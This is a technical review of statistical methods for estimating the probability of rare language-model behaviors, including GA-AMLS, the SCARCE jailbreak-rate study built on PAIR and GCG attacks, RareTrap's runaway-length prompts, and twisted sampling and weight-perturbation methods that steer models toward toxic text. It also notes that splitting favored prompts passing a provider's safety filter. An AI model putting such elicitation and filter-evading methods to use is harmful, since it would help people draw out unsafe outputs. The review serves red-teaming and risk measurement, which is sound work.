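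GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token. Based on Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one estimate takes roughly as much arithmetic as 8 million ordinary runs of the two-layer model, so estimating the probabilities of all 256 tokens for one distribution would take as much as about 2 billion runs. Direct Monte Carlo could use the same 2 billion prompts for every token at once, and a token of probability $10^{-8}$ would appear about 20 times on average. GA-AMLS should compare better on deeper models, because its score uses only the last step of the computation, and it already has the advantage when only a few tokens matter.

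### Activations that no text produces

The particles in GA-AMLS begin as real activations, but after the first moves they almost certainly match no prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that under standard training, different prompts almost surely lead to different final activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a random step has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one.

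*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result for activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The steered activations almost surely match no prompt. In tests on three small models, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual, without the steered behavior.

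However, a smooth distribution can give a good probability estimate without an exact match, as long as it puts the right amount of probability on the region where the event occurs. For example, a normal curve gives zero probability to exactly 60 heads in 100 coin tosses, but it puts the chance of 60 or more at 2.3%, close to the true 2.8%. The estimate may be poor far from the center. For 90 heads or more, the same curve gives a probability about 40 times too high, and it assigns some probability to more than 100 heads, which is impossible.

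GA-AMLS can fail in the same two ways. It estimates

$$\Pr_{u\sim\pi}[s(u)\ge0]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[s(f(x))\ge0],$$

and a sample of 65,536 activations contains little direct evidence about events much rarer than one in 65,536. Beyond that, the answer depends on the chosen formula. The prior also gives some probability to every region of activation space. If no prompt in the distribution could make the model output a certain token, GA-AMLS could still return a positive estimate, with no triggering prompt that anyone could check. The benchmark does not test this case, because all of its targets occurred in the reference sample.

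Parulekar and Liu reply that fitting the prior to activations from real prompts helps keep the particles near realistic values. They accept that this is only a partial solution and call the gap between activations and text a fundamental limitation, which QLD shares. They recommend combining the estimates with checks on actual inputs.

The reply is reasonable, but staying near the real activations is not enough if the prior gets how they vary together wrong. GA-AMLS also relies on an independence assumption, the kind that causes trouble for QLD. QLD treats two parts of the activation as independent but keeps the measured distribution of each part, whereas GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent and uses the same formula for each one's distribution. Its assumption is easier to state and replace, as Parulekar and Liu note, but it isn't weaker than QLD's.

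### What causes the deep underestimates?

Some GA-AMLS estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Either the chains moved too slowly to explore each level, or they correctly sampled a prior that gives the event too little probability.

Parulekar and Liu found little sign of slow chains. Acceptance rates stayed near the 57% target even in runs that badly underestimated the probability, but this is weak evidence because the program adjusts its step size to reach that rate. There is stronger evidence in the runs they examined, where the correlation between a particle's successive scores had an effective length of only 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 per level. Repeated runs also agreed closely, whereas slow chains would probably get stuck in different places each time. None of these checks would reveal a separate region that every run misses.

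The evidence against the prior is more direct, because changing it changed the results. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior | Deep underestimates |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
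| Normal | 11 of 12 |

They also tried giving the coordinates a common tail, so that an extreme value in one makes extreme values in the others more likely. This removed the one remaining deep underestimate. The choice of prior made little difference with English words and Python code ending in a colon.

These results make prior mismatch the more likely explanation, but they don't identify the right prior. The difference between the default and the shared-tail version comes from a single token. The test also counted only underestimates, and a prior with heavier tails could reduce those while making other estimates too high.

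### One token from a small model

The experiments cover a single output token, prompts made of independent random tokens, and models with at most four layers. The restriction on prompts may be the easiest to relax. The Alignment Research Center notes that QLD can be applied unchanged to other prompt distributions because it needs only a sample of activations, and the same is true of GA-AMLS. But activations from natural prompts might form clusters, for instance by language or topic, and a prior with a single peak would fit them poorly.

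Longer outputs are harder. For one token, the final activation contains everything the rest of the computation uses. To write a second token, the model also uses information stored in earlier layers and at earlier positions, so a single vector no longer determines the response. A judge's verdict on a paragraph depends on the whole sequence of tokens, and GA-AMLS cannot compute that verdict from the activation it moves.

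## Can levels be built from embeddings of text?

To estimate how often a judge would flag a whole response, GA-AMLS would need an embedding, a vector that summarizes all of the text. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) uses embeddings to define the levels of subset simulation and applies the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to do something it would normally refuse.

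### A score from the judge's hidden states

The embeddings come from the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. The program runs it on a finished response and averages the judge's last-layer hidden states into one vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network then compresses that vector to 64 numbers.

A geometric score $G$, which Wang and colleagues call a ruler, measures how close the compressed vector $z$ is to the region where failures occur. One version draws a line from the average normal embedding to the average failing one and measures how far along it a response lies. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures closeness to the cluster of failures while allowing for the cluster's shape. The version that worked best on jailbreaks uses the first principal component $v_1$, the direction in which the embeddings vary most:

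$$G(z)=(z-\bar z)\cdot v_1.$$

The program sets its levels adaptively, as ordinary subset simulation does.

The first test used MNIST images of handwritten digits with random perturbations. The five best scores gave average estimates within 0.3% of the direct Monte Carlo estimate of 0.0040, and their mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional subset simulation. However, each estimate took 660,000 to 715,000 queries, while the direct Monte Carlo estimate took only a million samples.

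For text, the embedding saves no judge calls, because it comes from the same judge run as the verdict. That run also produces the judge's logit, which is already a graded score whose top level is the event. Wang and colleagues compare their scores with one another but not with the logit, which is simpler.

### From a region to a jailbreak rate

The last level in the jailbreak study is a surrogate event $A$, in which $G$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The event of interest, $T$, is that the judge flags the response. Bayes' rule connects them, because there are two ways to write the probability that both occur:

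$$P(A)\,P(T\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }T)=P(T)\,P(A\mid T).$$

$P(T\mid A)$ is the precision of the region, the share of responses in it that are jailbreaks. $P(A\mid T)$ is its recall, the share of jailbreaks that fall inside it. Dividing by the recall gives the correction:

$$P(T)=P(A)\times C,\qquad C=\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 responses to attacks include 200 jailbreaks, and the region with the 250 highest-scoring responses contains 150 of them. The precision is $150/250=0.6$ and the recall is $150/200=0.75$, so $C=0.6/0.75=0.8$. The region holds 25% of the responses, and $0.25\times0.8=0.2$, which is the correct jailbreak rate of 20%.

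On the data used to compute $C$, this calculation works with any score. A score that ranked responses at random would put about 50 jailbreaks in the top quarter, for a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.25 and the same $C$ of 0.8. The calculation also adds no new information about that data, since computing the recall already requires a count of the jailbreaks. The correction is useful only if a $C$ measured on one population also holds for an unlabeled one.

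### The jailbreak study

Wang and colleagues generated their attacks with PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request based on another model's replies. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the attacker and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the target. A response counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. They started with about 200 requests from a public benchmark and produced 2,016 variants, 988 harmful and 1,028 benign. They ran 20 turns on each variant, which gave 40,320 records.

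Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded at any given turn, so these jailbreaks were not rare. Wang and colleagues make them rare by imagining a large "fleet" of queries in which only a fraction $\eta$ are PAIR attacks:

$$P(\text{jailbreak}\mid\text{fleet, turn }t)\approx\eta\,P(\text{jailbreak}\mid\text{PAIR, turn }t).$$

With $\eta=0.001$, the fleet's rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%. This population-level rate is the chance that a randomly chosen query produces a jailbreak, which Jones and colleagues call the average elicitation probability. It applies to a single turn. If each of five turns has a 10% success rate, the chance that an attack succeeds at least once could be from 10% to 50%, depending on whether the same attacks succeed each time.

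The reference values are the measured success rates multiplied by $\eta$. Wang and colleagues compared six families of scores with these reference values, using five turns and four values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table gives the results for the best threshold in each family.

| Score | Mean relative error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 2.6% | 12% |
| Line between the two averages | 2.8% | 12% |
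| Fisher discriminant | 17% | 124% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1,994% |
| Line between averages, rotated 90° | 3,996% | 22,510% |

The rotated line was the least accurate score here but the most accurate on MNIST, so success in one domain is a poor guide to success in another. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the score whose distribution for normal cases diverges most from its distribution for failures. This divergence had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, but with only six families, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.

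The 2.6% difference between the estimates and the references is smaller than two independent measurements should produce. The references have an average uncertainty of ±27.9%, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within that uncertainty. If ±27.9% is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14%, and even a perfect estimate from separate data would differ from the reference by about 11% on average. The smaller difference suggests that the estimates and the references share much of the same data, including its sampling errors.

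The study also estimates a probability that Wang and colleagues could calculate by multiplying two known factors, since they chose $\eta$ and counted the successful attacks. The experiment can show that the procedure reproduces this number, but it doesn't test the procedure on a probability too small to measure by direct counting. In a real deployment, $\eta$ is unknown, and assuming a value ten times too high would make the estimate ten times too high.

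Wang and colleagues also tested whether the correction carries over to a second collection of attacks, in the style of GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to a request. They kept the score and threshold from the PAIR data and set $\eta=0.001$, which made the target probability $7.60\times10^{-5}$. With the old $C$, the estimate was $4.38\times10^{-5}$, about 42% too low. After they recomputed $C$ from labeled GCG responses, the estimate was $7.82\times10^{-5}$, 2.93% too high.

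The new $C$ was about 1.8 times the old one. Only the old value would be available for an attack style that nobody has labeled. Someone with enough labels to refit $C$ could already count the successes directly, which made up 7.6% of this corpus. Sampling error also grew as the event became rarer. At $\eta=10^{-4}$, the refitted estimate was 45% too high with 20,000 samples, and 7% too high with 200,000 samples and more rounds of simulation.

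### The other 99.9% of queries

The fleet formula assumes that ordinary queries contribute almost nothing. At $\eta=0.001$ they make up 99.9% of all queries, so even a tiny error rate among them matters.

Take the earlier example, where 25% of attack responses fall in the region and $C=0.8$. In the fleet, attacks put 0.025% of all responses there, and the corrected estimate is 0.02%, as it should be. Now suppose that one ordinary response in 4,000 also scores above the threshold. The region's share rises to 0.05% and the estimate to 0.04%, twice the true rate. The recall is still 0.75, but the precision has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, so the old $C$ no longer applies. Wang and colleagues give the general formula for this bias:

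$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\times\frac{P(A\mid\text{ordinary query})}{P(A\mid\text{attack})}.$$

They attribute most of the error in the weaker scores to this leakage. A user could measure and subtract the leakage, but in the example, keeping the resulting error within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 400,000 queries, compared with about 500,000 to estimate the jailbreak rate itself to the same accuracy by direct Monte Carlo.

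The judge makes mistakes too, and $C$ does not correct them, because it treats the judge's verdicts as the truth. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate what share of views goes to violations. If the labeler catches a fraction $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everything else, a true rate $\theta$ produces a measured rate of

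$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

When violations account for 0.1% of views, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}.$$

Unlike precision, $r$ and $f$ do not change just because violations become rarer. They can still change with the kind of content, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for another model assumes the judge errs at the same rates on that model's responses.

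Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a jailbreak rate of 0.02%, that would be one false alarm in 50,000 harmless responses. Checking that a judge has a lower false alarm rate takes a very large sample of harmless responses. Wang and colleagues simply expect ordinary queries to contribute a negligible amount.

### Are the later samples real text?

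According to an appendix to *SCARCE*, the method changes only the score and generates samples for later levels with the usual Markov chain moves. Random perturbations can serve as the moves for images. For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues don't specify a move for altering a prompt or a response, or the proposal probabilities for the acceptance test.

Other details suggest that the simulation generates no new text. The reported running time for the best score is 289 milliseconds, enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to write a few words at most. Wang and colleagues also call the population in the GCG test a "constructed latent fleet," meaning one built from embeddings.

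If the program moves the embeddings at random, the moved points almost surely match no text, for the same reason that the particles in GA-AMLS match no prompt. The judge cannot evaluate 64 numbers without a response to read, so the program can check only the surrogate event and must rely on $C$ for the rest. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating behavior produced by changing a model's activations as evidence of what prompts can elicit, and recommend evaluating the two separately.

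If the program instead draws repeatedly from the stored records, every sample is real text, but the run can contain only jailbreaks the attacker already found. In either case, the later levels do not find new prompts that a developer could inspect.

### A bound in the other direction

*SCARCE* comes with a guarantee that holds at every level, even if the user stops early. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

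$$\hat P_l\le\frac{P_l}{\delta}\quad\text{for every level }l,$$

where $\hat P_l$ is the running estimate and $P_l$ the true probability of reaching that level. The proof assumes that no step overestimates its conditional probability on average. The ratio $\hat P_l/P_l$ then has an average of at most 1, and a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time. A result called Ville's inequality extends this from one level to all of them.

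At 95% confidence, the estimate $\hat P_l$ is less than 20 times the true probability $P_l$, which gives the lower limit $P_l\ge 0.05\,\hat P_l$. An estimate of $10^{-4}$ would imply a true probability of at least $5\times10^{-6}$, but the true probability could also be $10^{-2}$ or higher. Because the guarantee doesn't limit underestimation, a program that always returned zero would satisfy it.

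The appendix nevertheless ends by calling the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound." A developer who took that literally could conclude that a model was safe, even though this bound, unlike those from independent samples, does not limit the risk from above. Even the lower limit applies to $P(A)\times C$, so it may not hold for the true jailbreak rate if the correction $C$ is wrong for the population.

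### RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that also moves a continuous variable but converts every value of it into a real prompt. The variable $z$ is a list of 200 independent standard normal numbers. RareTrap converts $z$ to text using a surrogate model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token in its vocabulary. The surrogate can be the model under test or a small open model such as Qwen3-0.6B.

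For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, the program computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space:

$$e_\ell(z)=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}QR_\ell z.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the center and covariance of the token embeddings, $Q$ is a random matrix that maps the 200 numbers into the larger space, and $R_\ell$ is a rotation specific to position $\ell$. The program replaces each point with the nearest token, decodes the 40 tokens into text, and sends the text to the target model as a prompt. It needs no access to the target's internals.

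This construction also removes the difficulty of calculating a prompt's probability. The program fixes $Q$ and the rotations before the run, so a prompt's probability is simply the chance that $z$ falls in the region that decodes to it. A Markov chain can move $z$ and use only the normal density in its acceptance test. Each coordinate $z_d$ shifts by a random amount to $z'_d$, and the shift succeeds with probability

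$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{-(z_d'^2-z_d^2)/2}\right\}.$$

After trying all 200 coordinates, the program decodes the new prompt, runs the target on it and keeps the move if the response meets the current level. Between levels it adjusts the size of the shifts, aiming for 30% of moves to succeed.

RareTrap measures two kinds of runaway response, both of which waste computing resources. One is length, with the rare event set at 20,000 tokens or more. The other is a repetition score,

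$$r_{\text{rep}}=1-D_2D_3D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the number of different $n$-token sequences in the response divided by the total number of such sequences. A response with no repeated sequences scores 0. The threshold is 0.99, which a response reaches if, for example, each $D_n$ is about 0.21.

The program starts with 200 random prompts and stops if at least 20 of them cause the event. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 and begins splitting. At each level it keeps the worst 100 responses and extends each into a chain of nine more samples, so every further level takes 900 runs of the target.

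### The numbers from RareTrap

The experiments cover 40 combinations of open-weight model, surrogate and behavior, plus two frontier models. In 16 of the 40, the first 200 prompts were enough, so no splitting took place. The smallest probability among the rest was $4.1\times10^{-4}$, for repetition in Qwen3-14B.

When run through their APIs, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an estimated 1.3% probability of passing 20,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort had an estimated 0.034% probability. The Claude estimate took 3,700 runs, and direct Monte Carlo with that many runs would produce about one hit on average. Splitting would have a relative error of about 17% if the samples at each level were independent. The real error is probably larger, because a chain of nine moves with 30% acceptance changes its prompt only about three times.

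In four configurations with five runs each, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct Monte Carlo. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those checks.

Estimates for longer responses show how noisy single runs can be. For four configurations, the paper also estimates the probability of responses much longer than 20,000 tokens, which cannot be higher than the probability of passing 20,000. But with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768, and the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 rose from 0.93% at 20,000 to 1.5% at 100,000. Sampling error or a new random $Q$ could explain these increases, and either would make a single estimate uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

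Ties may also distort the estimates. They occur because lengths are whole numbers and a small shift in $z$ can decode to the same prompt. The paper acknowledges that RareTrap doesn't correct for them. In one test with a 100-dimensional $z$, the level stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds in a row. The algorithm multiplies the estimate by 0.1 for each completed level, so the repeated level, which excludes nothing, would make the result ten times too low. The paper gives no probability for that run.

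The choice of surrogate matters more than any of this. These are the estimated probabilities of passing 20,000 tokens for the eight models tested with both kinds of surrogate:

| Target model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
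| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Each surrogate produces a different distribution of prompts, so models can be compared fairly only within the second column, where they all receive prompts from the same distribution. Neither column estimates how often real users would see the behavior. The prompts are short strings of characters from mixed scripts with no clear request, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the fourth level, the blocked share had fallen to about 30%, because splitting favored prompts that passed the filter.

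Length is also an unusually convenient score. Every response has a length, the event is defined by a threshold on it, and no correction like $C$ is necessary. Length also helps predict the event well before it happens. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, about 1% of responses passed 645 tokens, and a third of those went on past 20,000. A jailbreak has no comparable scale, so using RareTrap to estimate jailbreak rates would require a graded judge. It would also require a different way of generating prompts, because random character strings rarely contain a harmful request for the model to refuse.

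## Can intermediate levels train a guide for generation?

Weighted ensemble keeps the model's token probabilities unchanged and only chooses which partial texts to continue. Guided methods change the token probabilities to make the rare event more likely, then use weights to correct for the change. A good guide can greatly reduce the sampling needed, but most guides learn from examples of the event, which are scarce when the event is rare. Intermediate levels are one way to address this scarcity, because a guide can train on milder events first.

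### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from the distribution that examples of the event follow:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{P(x)\,\mathbf 1[x\in A]}{p}.$$

This is the model's distribution restricted to responses in the event $A$. The normalizing constant $p$ is the probability we want. Zhao and colleagues also allow a graded potential $\phi(x)$ in place of the indicator. The normalizing constant $Z$ is then the average of $\phi$ over ordinary responses.

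A twist function $\hat\psi_t$ gives each partial text a number that estimates its future. The best possible twist is the prefix value, up to a constant factor. The twist steers generation by changing the probability of each next token:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t}).$$

One small network can read the model's last hidden state and output the log twist $\ln\hat\psi_t$ for every possible next token at once. The program then adds these numbers to the model's logits.

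The algorithm repeats three steps for each token, with $N$ particles:

1. Draw the next token of each particle from $q$.
2. Give each particle the incremental weight
$$w_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}\times\frac{\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\hat\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$
3. Draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to $w_t$.

The starting value $\hat\psi_0$ is 1. At the last token, the judge's verdict (1 or 0) replaces $\hat\psi_T$, and no further resampling is necessary. The estimate is the product of the average weights:

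$$\hat p=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_t^{(i)}.$$

This gives the right answer on average. Without step 3, the product of the weights along a single text is $P(x)/q(x)$ if the text is in the event and 0 otherwise, because each intermediate twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. This product is the ordinary importance sampling weight. Resampling preserves the average because the mean weight at each token records the probability that the resampled particles represent.

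Splitting during generation is the special case where the model itself chooses the tokens and the twist is 1 for partial texts above a level and 0 for those below. Each average weight is then the fraction of particles that pass, which gives the usual splitting estimate. This works as long as every text in the event passes every level as it is generated.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, the first is either "Sure" or "Sorry", and the second determines whether the response is harmful.

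| First token | Probability | Chance that harm follows | Contribution to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| Sorry | 0.8 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 |

The true probability is $p=0.001$. With perfect twists of 0.004 for "Sure" and 0.00025 for "Sorry", the guided model writes "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, in proportion to their contributions to $p$. The first weight is $(0.2/0.8)\times0.004=0.001$ for "Sure" and $(0.8/0.2)\times0.00025=0.001$ for "Sorry". If the guide also picks only harmful second tokens, in the right proportions, the second weight is always 1, so every run returns exactly 0.001, even with one particle.

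Now suppose the twist for "Sorry" is 0.001, four times too high. The guided model writes the two openings equally often, and the first weight is 0.0016 for both. The second weight is 1 after "Sure" and $0.00025/0.001=0.25$ after "Sorry", so it averages 0.625. This corrects the error in the twist, since the average estimate is $0.0016\times0.625=0.001$. However, the estimates from individual runs now vary with how many particles start with each word.

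The twists help much less if we sample tokens from the original model and use the twists only to choose which particles to copy. Resampling still raises the share of "Sure" to about 80%, but the second token is harmful only about once in 300 tries. With 100 particles, about 72% of runs return zero, compared with 90% for direct Monte Carlo.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in a test with TinyStories-33M. The event was a story to which a classifier assigned a more than 99% probability of being toxic, and ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. The estimate eventually became accurate, with enough particles, when learned twists only guided the resampling. Using the twists to change the token probabilities as well reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no noticeable difference.

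The accuracy check used a lower and an upper bound on $\ln p$ that approach each other as $N$ grows. The lower bound is the average of $\ln\hat p$ over runs. The upper bound requires a genuine example of the event, which the program inserts as one particle and keeps through every resampling step. If the guide gives too little probability to that kind of text, the inserted particle has large weights and the bounds stay far apart. The check can expose a guide that misses part of the event, but someone first has to find an example of that part without relying on the guide.

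### Learning from an event that hardly ever happens

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrastive twist learning. At each position $t$, training adjusts the network's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb E_{\sigma}\big[\nabla\ln\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t})\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla\ln\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\pi_t\propto P\,\hat\psi_t$ is the distribution of partial texts that the current twist implies. The first term raises the twist on the openings of texts in the event. The second lowers it on openings that the twist already favors, and the two cancel once the distributions match.

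The first term requires examples of the event. We can get them by sampling from the original model and keeping only the hits, or by sampling from the current guided model and weighting each text $x$ by $\mathbf 1[x\in A]\,P(x)/q(x)$. Before the guide is trained, both methods rarely produce a hit. If $p=10^{-5}$ and each update uses 1,000 responses, 99% of the early updates contain no example.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out a deeper circularity. The prefix value starts at $p$, so anyone who had the perfect twist would already know $p$.

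A guide can sometimes learn even when hits are scarce. In the toxic-story test, contrastive learning succeeded with weighted samples instead of exact ones. Once a batch contains a hit, the guide can make similar hits more common and learn from those. However, it may learn to produce whatever kind of hit turned up first.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on 21 prompt-behavior pairs, with behavior probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B and behaviors that were easy to check, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. The methods received only a yes or no for whether each response showed the behavior, and a method failed if less than 10% of its final samples did. With budgets of about 500,000 model runs, most failures of the published training methods were on tasks with probabilities below $10^{-4}$.

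None of those methods, including contrastive twist learning, clearly beat a simple baseline that fine-tunes the model on examples from ordinary sampling. But the baseline doesn't help if one only wants the probability. With about four million runs, it uses roughly three million for ordinary sampling, in which even the rarest behavior would appear about 30 times. That is enough for direct Monte Carlo to estimate the behavior's probability with a relative error of 18%. At their largest budget, the fine-tuned models gave importance sampling estimates that were off by a factor of about four on average, using 960 samples each.

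### A curriculum of milder events

Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng, who also worked on the weighted ensemble study, proposed Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, applying contrastive twist learning to samples with progressively higher scores.

This kind of curriculum avoids the empty first batch. The ordinary model produces plenty of texts above a low level $L_1$, and these train the first twist. With that twist, the model produces many more texts above $L_1$, some of which also exceed $L_2$. The program weights the texts above $L_2$ by $P(x)/q(x)$ so that they represent the original model's distribution there, then trains the next twist on them. This repeats until the level is the event itself.

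Suppose $p=10^{-6}$, with six levels, each reached by a tenth of the texts that reach the previous one. Collecting 1,000 examples of the event by ordinary sampling would take about a billion responses. If each twist worked perfectly, 10,000 responses per level would give 1,000 examples for the next round of training, and the six levels would take 60,000 responses in all. Real twists are imperfect, so the weights vary and 1,000 examples carry less information than 1,000 equally weighted ones would.

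Unlike the levels in subset simulation, levels used to train a guide need not contribute factors to the estimate, because the user can freeze the last twist and estimate $p$ from a fresh run. Mistakes at earlier levels then affect the estimate only through the quality of the final guide. Reusing the training samples for the estimate would remove this protection, because the twist would depend on the samples it helps weight.

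Training a guide adds work. Liu and colleagues say they developed weighted ensemble, which requires no training, to avoid learning a separate sampling distribution.

The curriculum also needs a graded score, so it has the same problems with plateaus and misleading scores as splitting. Xun and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark for this reason. They argue that most behaviors of interest either happen or don't, such as an agent trying to hack a website, and that someone has to design a useful intermediate signal for each one. This objection is fair for many agent failures but weaker for toxicity or response length, which already have graded scores.

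A misleading score can also make the first twist favor the wrong openings. The weights $P(x)/q(x)$ correct for this on average, but the next round may contain few or no examples of the neglected openings.

### Moving the model closer to the target

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) also approach a rare target in stages, but they keep the target fixed and change the model. They fine-tune the model on its own guided output so that the next twist has to correct a smaller difference between the model and the target.

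The test again used TinyStories-33M and a toxicity classifier. The target gave each story extra weight according to its probability of being toxic:

$$\sigma(x)\propto P(x)\,\phi(x),\qquad \phi(x)=P(\text{toxic}\mid x)^{\beta}.$$

One can draw exact samples by generating ordinary stories and accepting each with probability $\phi(x)$. With $\beta=1$, this method accepted 0.99% of stories, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.378. With $\beta=10$, it accepted only 0.06%, and the average was 0.913. Kim and colleagues used the stricter target, $\beta=10$, for their main experiments.

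Their procedure first trains a twist for the original model $P_0$ and generates stories with it. The model is then fine-tuned on those stories to give $P_1$, a new twist is trained for $P_1$, and the cycle repeats. Because the underlying model has changed, the potential must change too:

$$\phi_m(x)=\frac{P_0(x)\,\phi(x)}{P_m(x)}.$$

The product $P_m\phi_m$ then equals $P_0\phi$, so every generation has the same target. Without the correction, the weights would measure how often the altered model writes toxic stories rather than how often the original model does.

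The stories became more toxic with each generation while remaining varied, and later generations needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity. The method also outperformed two standard ways of fine-tuning the model toward toxic output. Kim and colleagues did not estimate event probabilities, but they did report a relevant measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the guided model. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it fell from 7.97 to 7.03 and then to 7.02.

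An importance sampler needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples for a reliable estimate, so the first round of self-distillation cut the number needed from about 2,900 to 1,100, and the second hardly changed it. On the same story model and opening, Zhao and colleagues reached a KL divergence of 1.07 for the milder target with $\beta=1$, which corresponds to about three samples. The contrast supports the idea behind a curriculum, that milder targets are much easier to learn.

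For the stricter target, the untouched model may even be the better sampler. Its divergence is

$$\mathbb E_\sigma[\ln\phi(x)]-\ln Z,$$

where $Z$ is the acceptance rate of 0.0006. The second part is about 7.4, and an average toxicity of 0.913 makes the first part $-0.9$ or lower. The original model's divergence is therefore about 6.5 at most, below that of all three guided models. The guides produced toxic stories far more often, but they probably missed some of the ways in which the original model produces them. Resampling can repair part of this, and the divergence describes the guided model without it.

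Self-distillation also depends on a potential that is positive for every story, so that even in the first batch some stories have a higher potential than others. With a strict yes-or-no event, the first batch could contain no hits, leaving nothing to train on.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples in another way. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ and uses the altered model as the sampling distribution:

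$$q_\delta(x)=P_{\theta+\delta}(x),\qquad \hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\in A]\,\frac{P_\theta(x_i)}{q_\delta(x_i)}.$$

A yes-or-no rule still defines the event, but a separate differentiable signal, called a surrogate, guides the training. If the event is, say, the appearance of a particular word, a natural surrogate would be the probability of that word at each step, which gives a gradient even when none of the sampled texts contains the word.

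Optimizing strongly for the surrogate can make the altered model repeat a few easy versions of the event and rarely produce the others. A penalty therefore helps keep its token probabilities close to the original model's. The program adjusts the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones. The effective sample size falls when a few samples dominate the estimate.

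Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events based on the presence of tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct Monte Carlo, counting the computation used for training.

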